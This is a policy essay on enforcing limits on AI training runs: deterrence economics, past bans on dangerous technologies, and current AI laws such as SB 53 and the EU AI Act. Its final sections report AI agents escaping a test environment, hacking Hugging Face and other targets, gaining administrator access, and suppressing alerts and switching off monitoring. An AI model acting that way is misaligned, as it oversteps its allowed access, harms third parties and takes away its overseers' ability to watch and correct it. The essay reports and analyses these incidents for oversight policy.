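An authority cannot collect more in fines than the violator has. Suppose a start-up with $500 million in assets expects to make $2 billion from an illegal training run and can move that money out of the authority's reach. No fine will deter it, even if it is certain of getting caught, because the authority can take at most $500 million, whether the maximum fine is $1 billion or $10 billion. Its investors may encourage the violation, because the law usually limits their losses to the money they put in but lets them share in whatever the company makes.

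Becker's calculation also assumes that the authority can still punish a violator who succeeds. A developer might believe that a sufficiently powerful system would bring it so much money or influence that no government would dare to punish it, or that the government would want the system for itself. It would then expect a penalty only if its project failed. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of a success worth $50 billion, and a 50% chance of a $600 million fine if it fails. The chance of success is worth $5 billion on average, while the expected fine is only $270 million. To deter the developer, the fine would have to exceed $11 billion. Deterrence depends on what the developer believes beforehand, so it could go ahead even if it is quite wrong about its prospects.

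Very harsh penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too severe. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) tested this with trials from 1772 to 1871 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, a period when Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. The chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points after abolition and stayed higher, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). If doubling a penalty halves the chance that a court will impose it, the average penalty stays the same. Penalties for AI companies are much less severe than death, but a judge might well hesitate to bankrupt a large employer or shut off a service that hospitals use.

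The law also needs to reserve harsher penalties for worse offenses. A kidnapper who already faces execution has no legal reason to spare the victim. Economists call the deterrent effect of these added penalties "marginal deterrence". Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, compared the sentences of American prisoners across states over 50 years and found patterns consistent with the theory. Their data cover how states punish but not how offenders respond. If a law imposed its maximum penalty on any training run above a threshold, a developer that had gone slightly over would have no legal reason to stop there and would have a strong incentive to destroy its records.

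Regulators can reduce this problem by raising penalties in steps and by charging less to violators who report themselves. Shimshack and Ward cite a proof by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that such a discount need not encourage violations. In the example of the $600 million fine and the one-in-six chance, a regulator could charge anyone who confessed just under $100 million. Breaking the rule would cost almost the same on average as before, but the regulator would learn of the violation. The discount would not help with a developer that thought it was unlikely to be caught.

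### Prison and the loss of a licence

Fines may be the wrong penalty for this kind of violation. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat the choice between fines and prison as a basic question about enforcement. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, while the executive who ordered the violation may have collected a bonus and moved on. But a company cannot serve an employee's prison sentence. Prison can also deter people who could never pay a large enough fine, and Becker observes that a given sentence usually costs more to people who could earn more outside, as AI executives and senior researchers could. A company with little cash can still lose years of future profit if it loses its licence.

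The best experimental support comes from a randomised trial by David Weisburd and two colleagues, which Nagin describes. They found that the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines. However, the court already knew who had not paid, so the threat was nearly certain to be carried out. The trial shows that the threat of a short sentence can work when detection is not a problem.

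Water pollution law provides weaker evidence about employees, who risk prison for false discharge reports while the company pays the penalties for the pollution itself. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, which would suggest they lied at other times. They found no significant difference. The reports were probably fairly honest, though fear of prison may not be the reason.

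Severe penalties also sometimes fail to deter. Volkswagen's engineers used software to cheat on American emissions tests for years, even though the law provided for prison, and two of the company's employees were eventually imprisoned. The engineers may have expected that nobody would find the software. Simpson and colleagues found too few studies to judge whether laws deter individuals from corporate crime.

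Taking away a licence may run into the same difficulty as the death penalty did at the Old Bailey. It could end a developer's whole business, so a regulator might be reluctant to do it.

Personal liability and licences would probably strengthen a system that already catches violators, particularly if staff who feared prison refused to take part or told the regulator. But there is little reason to think they could make up for a low chance of detection.

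### Stopping a violation under way

The threat of a penalty works by changing what people expect to happen if they break a rule. Once someone has decided to take the risk, the threat has failed, and the authorities need a way to stop the act itself. Under a licensing system, they can refuse permission in advance, and the law can forbid chip suppliers and cloud companies to serve anyone without a licence. A court can issue an injunction ordering a developer to stop, and officials can cut off the power or seize the chips.

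For many offences, such as tax evasion, it matters little whether the authority acts during the violation or afterwards. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model, a fine will not remove the copies from other people's computers. If a system escapes human control, there may be no court left to impose a fine. The more permanent the harm, the more enforcement depends on stopping attempts that the threat of punishment did not deter.

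Nagin draws a similar distinction in policing, between officers who catch offenders after a crime and officers whose visible presence prevents one. He calls the second group sentinels and believes they do most of the deterring. Studies of rapid response to emergency calls found no increase in arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone. An AI regulator that investigated only after a model was released would have the same problem. It would do better with inspectors or monitoring equipment at the data centre while the chips were running.

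Interrupting a training run also works against violators whom fines cannot deter. If officials seize the chips, a company cannot finish its run on them, even if it has no assets to pay a fine with or expected its finished system to put it above the law. Developers who foresee this have less reason to start, because they would pay for staff and electricity and get nothing in return.

However, the authority would often have to act before anyone had proved a violation, and it would sometimes be wrong. Developers routinely save their progress during training, so they could resume a run that was interrupted by mistake. Because this reduces the harm of a mistake, a court could reasonably order a short pause on weaker evidence than it would need for a conviction. But a pause could still cost a company millions of dollars and let a competitor catch up. Officials could also abuse the power to halt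 a business on suspicion, and a licensing system delays every honest developer in order to stop a few dishonest ones.

Seizure works best before a model is finished, because chips are bulky and expensive to replace, while anyone who has the finished model can copy it onto a few drives and hide it. An injunction works only if the developer fears the consequences of disobeying or somebody can cut off its electricity. A court can't count on either with a foreign government, which would have to agree to stop or yield to sanctions or military force.

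## How well have bans on dangerous technologies been enforced?

Governments have used treaties, sanctions and air strikes to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They have also banned biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and the birth of gene-edited children, usually with much weaker means of enforcement. Somebody has broken each of these bans, and some violations went unnoticed for more than a decade.

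### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and forbids about 185 other members from acquiring any. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not break the treaty by building theirs. Only governments have made a bomb, because enriched uranium and plutonium come from large, specialised plants. Members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and let its inspectors check it.

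The evidence suggests that at least five members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worked secretly towards a nuclear bomb: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre regularly in the 1980s without noticing secret work in nearby buildings. They learned how far the work had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about 17 years after Iran began working on enrichment. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA investigated Iran's undeclared activities until 2015 and opened another major investigation in 2019.

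The IAEA's first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, produced samples that contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. But after a decade of talks and a deal that collapsed, North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after secret negotiations and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts.

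Five violators out of 185 would put compliance at about 97%. One of the five got the bomb, and the case of another, Iran, is still open. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since most members never wanted one and several relied on American protection. Taiwan and South Korea both dropped weapons programmes under American pressure. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions had quietly deterred other countries that depended on the United States.

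### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Many governments, and perhaps smaller groups, could break it, because a weapons laboratory uses much the same equipment as a vaccine factory.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention but greatly expanded its own weapons programme at about the time the ban took effect in 1975. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe it. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to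 Britain and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

No country punished Russia for breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and Britain arranged mutual visits with Russia, but these ended in the mid-1990s before any outsider had seen Russia's main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. Negotiators also spent years designing an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

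The Soviet case is a reason not to rely on a large staff to expose a secret project. But the Soviet Union was a police state that could stop its scientists from travelling or talking, and an American AI company has no such power over its employees.

### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and from 2010 it banned nearly all production of CFCs worldwide. One CFC, CFC-11, is useful for making insulating foam. Many chemical firms could produce it, and it cost foam makers less than the legal substitutes.

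Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, were about 13,000 tonnes a year (roughly a quarter) higher in 2014 to 2016 than in the decade to 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam companies in China, and 18 admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest, partly because much of the world has few monitoring stations.

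Scientists took about five years to notice the increase in emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, and another year to locate the main source. China inspected its foam industry, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some of those responsible. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase.

The ban survived these violations because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. CFC-11 emissions had exceeded 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so a few years of cheating on this scale probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. It also helped that the violators were companies whose government was willing to act against them once other countries knew.

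### Gene-edited children

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting child can pass on. No treaty bans it worldwide, but Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China's 2003 rules for fertility clinics prohibited this, but without a specific criminal penalty. The tools are cheap, so a skilled biologist with help from a clinic could attempt heritable editing almost anywhere.

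He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in 2017 with a forged ethics approval, and one of the women gave birth to gene-edited twin girls in 2018. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found the trial in a public registry and reported it that November, about twenty months after the recruiting began. He Jiankui then announced the births himself, shortly before he was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong. Several foreign researchers had known of his plans, but apparently none alerted the authorities.

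China halted He Jiankui's embryo-editing work within days, but a second woman was already pregnant and gave birth to another edited child in 2019. A court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Nobody has confirmed another case since, though this may be due more to most scientists' disapproval and the lack of money in it so far than to deterrence. A violator who avoided publicity would also be hard to find. Investors have begun to take an interest, and the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to research embryo editing.

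### Air strikes on nuclear programmes

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, concluded in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme. Defenders of the strike reply that with a working reactor, Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

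The Gulf War of 1991 ended Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, though United Nations inspectors probably contributed more to this than the bombing did. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the air campaign, planners had listed two nuclear targets when the war began. Inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear weapons sites.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. There is no sign that Syria tried to replace it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and had few experts of its own, and civil war broke out there in 2011.

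Iran had a larger programme and far more expertise. Under a 2015 deal, it sent enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections well beyond the IAEA's usual ones, until President Trump withdrew from the deal in his first term (Bunn 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). By June 2025, Iran could have turned its uranium stockpile into weapons-grade material in less than two weeks and was probably only months from a first weapon (Zimmt 2025, *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point*). American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one (Arms Control Association, *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*).

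On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Trump claimed that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, but early intelligence assessments suggested they had set it back by perhaps months (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*).

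American agencies estimated that Iran would have needed nine months to build a weapon before the strikes and about a year after them. The estimate was still a year in May 2026, after a second, longer war had begun on 28 February (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*). In that war the United States aimed mainly at conventional forces, although Israel hit some nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said in a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald that Iran was thought to have kept all its nuclear material. That includes enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (Ynet, 2026, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*).

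The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, viewed the strikes more favourably, finding that they had killed key personnel and badly damaged Iran's ability to turn uranium into a working weapon, as Vilches Arguello (2026) reported in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. This finding and the estimate of a year could both be right, because so much of the effort of building a weapon goes into making the enriched uranium.

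On 17 June 2026, Trump signed an initial agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement did not end the fighting. By late July, American analysts saw the two countries as stuck between peace and war and thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

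As of 19 November 2026, Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the previous quarter they had visited only an undamaged power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. It does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that blaming Iran for this reverses cause and effect (Press TV, run by the Iranian state broadcaster, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

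The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment, but they also deprived the outside world of its best source of information about what remained. Iran has no known bomb a year and a half after the first attack, but there was no evidence before the attack that it had decided to build one.

### Is high compliance good news?

The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate terms they can accept and their officials then follow the rules largely from habit. The Chayeses thought states usually break treaties because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks money or expertise, or change takes longer than the negotiators expected. They preferred reporting, technical help and persuasion to sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise. The Montreal Protocol works partly this way. Richer countries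 pay into a fund that has spent billions of dollars helping poorer ones replace banned chemicals, much as American regulators helped small sewage works that could not afford to comply.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suspected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little. Suppose two rivals would each build 100 missiles without a treaty. A limit of 95 would get nearly perfect compliance but hardly change anything. A limit of 20 would save both a lot of money, but a state that secretly built 100 would have five times as many as its rival. Downs and his colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties generally need stronger punishment for violations.

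In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Compliance with that treaty is weak evidence that the two governments would have obeyed a complete ban.

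The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol counts against the view of Downs and his colleagues, since it required whole industries to change their products and most of them did. However, the substitutes were affordable, and the protocol restricts trade with non-members. The Soviet weapons programme counts much more strongly against the Chayeses' view, because the Soviet government neither misread the convention nor lacked the means to obey it. A limit that stopped leading AI developers from building their next models would require a very large change in behaviour, so the good general record of treaties gives little reason to expect compliance with it.

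### Why some technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look for an explanation in the technology itself. They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They studied some of these in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

They considered how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and ordinary industry use it. The first depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer. Wider use makes inspections riskier for the host, because an inspector may see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

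Long-range missiles became easier to control. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in the 1960s, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were mostly in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could easily tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

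Spacecraft became harder to regulate. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

An enrichment plant can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is making. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses, and an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Modern biotechnology is widely used, and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology. Of these five, only biotechnology is subject to an arms control treaty, and nobody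 can properly verify compliance with it.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and see little hope for treaties limiting its military uses. The theory fits their five cases well, but that is a small sample, and they chose the categories and assigned the cases themselves. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so their comparison includes no limits on computing hardware.

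More importantly, their prediction is about telling military AI from civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so an inspector would need to know how much computation a run used but not what the model was for. Inspections would still carry a risk of espionage. Daley, who applies their theory to AI computing, places it between missile silos and biotechnology. Large data centres are easy to spot and depend on chips from a few suppliers, but the same chips may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A foreign monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how its leading companies train their models.

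### How AI computing compares

| | Inputs | Sites | Who could break the ban | What a violator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium, very hard to make | Large plants, some underground | A few dozen states | Military power and prestige |
| Biological weapons | Ordinary laboratory equipment | Resemble vaccine plants | Many states, perhaps small groups | Uncertain military value |
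| CFC-11 | Common chemicals | Small factories, but the gas is detectable | Many firms | Modest savings |
| Gene-edited children | Cheap tools and a willing clinic | Ordinary laboratories | Many scientists | Fame, perhaps fees later |
| Large AI training runs | Advanced chips from a few suppliers | Largest sites conspicuous, small ones not | Large companies and richer states, with more to come | Possibly billions of dollars, and military power |

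AI computing is most like nuclear technology in that both depend on a scarce input. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. But governments can treat almost any unexplained quantity of highly enriched uranium as suspicious because it has few civilian uses, while companies buy AI chips by the million for legitimate work.

Nuclear weapons earn no money, which has probably helped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese foam makers illegally used CFC-11 to save a little on each tonne of chemicals, and an AI developer could gain far more by breaking the rules. Scientists abroad could measure the CFC-11 emissions without permission because the gas spread through the atmosphere, whereas a training run leaves no similar worldwide trace.

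He Jiankui's trial was cheap and small, and it was discovered partly because he wanted recognition. A company that sold access to a banned model would also attract attention, but a government that kept one for its own use would not. The authorities also acted too late to prevent the birth of a third gene-edited baby, and they could likewise act too late to contain an AI model if somebody had already copied it. Even an air strike on the data centre, which some supporters of an AI treaty would allow as a last resort, would not destroy copies held elsewhere.

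Timing may be the biggest difference between these bans and rules on AI. Outsiders took about 17 years to expose Iran's enrichment work and five to notice the new CFC-11 emissions, and even the gene-editing trial ran for twenty months. Such delays were sometimes tolerable because a nuclear programme takes many years to produce a bomb, but an AI training run lasts only months. A large data centre takes longer to build and is hard to hide, so a developer starting from nothing would give some warning, but one that already had a large data centre for lawful purposes would not.

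## Are AI developers obeying the laws that already apply to them?

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already bind the largest AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to write down and publish how they manage risk, and to report serious accidents. None of them limits the size of a training run. There is no public sign that anyone has paid a fine under the California or EU law. The evidence on compliance so far consists mainly of one disputed accusation, a large lawsuit that relies on much older law, and developers' patchy record of keeping voluntary promises.

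### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about their risks. The law leaves the substance of the framework largely to the developer,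 so a company can comply by committing to very little, as long as it keeps those commitments.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would have to report incidents but would face no fine under the law for failing to do so.

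An earlier draft of the law was stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to register with the state and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It will require large developers to pass an independent audit every year from 2028. No other American state requires this. John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and thinks mandatory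 transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The EU's rules are stricter than California's. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, its developer must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model to test it, and the Commission can order a company to take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

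It is too early to judge European enforcement by its results, because the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026. A fine in the first four months would have been very quick by EU standards. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and took two years to fine it. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Most leading American developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but neither choice breaks the law.

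The idea behind SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), is that companies design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies then check their claims. So far the checking is the weaker part. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no independent means of verification in either the Californian or the New York law. Ziosi and colleagues still consider SB 53 a critical first step because it produces evidence for later laws, but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

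### An argument about wording

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

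OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a developer to choose its own plan, follow it and tell the truth about it.

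The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A case would have been hard to win because the state would have had to prove what OpenAI meant by its own phrase, and then perhaps that the model had an ability OpenAI could measure only indirectly. The maximum penalty for one violation would have been $1 million.

A smaller California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic published them, but xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their right to free speech. The state had not yet enforced AB 2013 when Sokhansanj wrote about the case for the Institute for Law & AI, and he expected similar constitutional arguments against other transparency laws. A developer that planned to cheat would have no reason to make its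 objection public by going to court.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The agents were attempting a cybersecurity test. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw and used stolen login details to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch, so outsiders noticed the problem first, as they did with Volkswagen.

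State officials responded within two weeks. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states also urged OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show they were safe, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general announced that the state had issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

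California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law nationally, was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

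Yet the state's view was that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53, as Pho (2026) explained in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
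3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of injuries or of damage close to $1 billion. That leaves the fourth kind. The agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether its designers meant to provoke an escape, whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe.

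OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which seems to fit the fourth kind better. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. That requirement might well have covered the Hugging Face attack.

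### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, almost four months after the company disclosed the attack. The complaint lists at its head California's unfair competition law and an 1872 section of its Civil Code on public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to hand over any profits from its allegedly risky practices (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

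These laws let him seek more than the limited fine available under SB 53. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it, which here could mean restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Penalties under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties under that law and a similar one on advertising against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

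Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

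OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major developer has identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. In early December, less than three weeks after the case began, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

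Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, California still did not have a full list of the incidents several weeks after serving a subpoena, even though it is the most populous state, has legal power to demand documents, and is where OpenAI is based.

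Bonta may have had another means of enforcement. When he approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a POLITICO story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The lawsuit is weak evidence that OpenAI broke the new AI laws. Bonta alleges that the company violated its internal policies, and SB 53 penalises a large developer for departing from its published framework, but those policies may not be part of that framework. The lawsuit is better evidence that a developer can lose control of its models, accidentally attack another company and still not have to report it under a law that legislators wrote partly to address loss of control.

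### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI said that one of the models in the attack was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a new model available to others, so a developer doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps inside the company. Kwon and Casper had warned about this kind of internal use in January 2026, six months before the attack.

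Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can examine a model on public sale, but not one that only the developer's staff can use. An internal model may also be more dangerous, because companies often remove the safeguards that make a public model refuse harmful requests, and may allow the internal version to change their code or start training runs. Internal models can also change from week to week, and they have no release date on which a regulator could expect a new assessment.

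The laws also address internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The state does not receive the test results behind the summary. The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word. Kwon and Casper read the EU's rules as probably applying when a company uses a model for its own purposes, unless the system serves only scientific research. However, developers have to submit their detailed reports only when they put a model on the market. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their plans before they test a drug on people.

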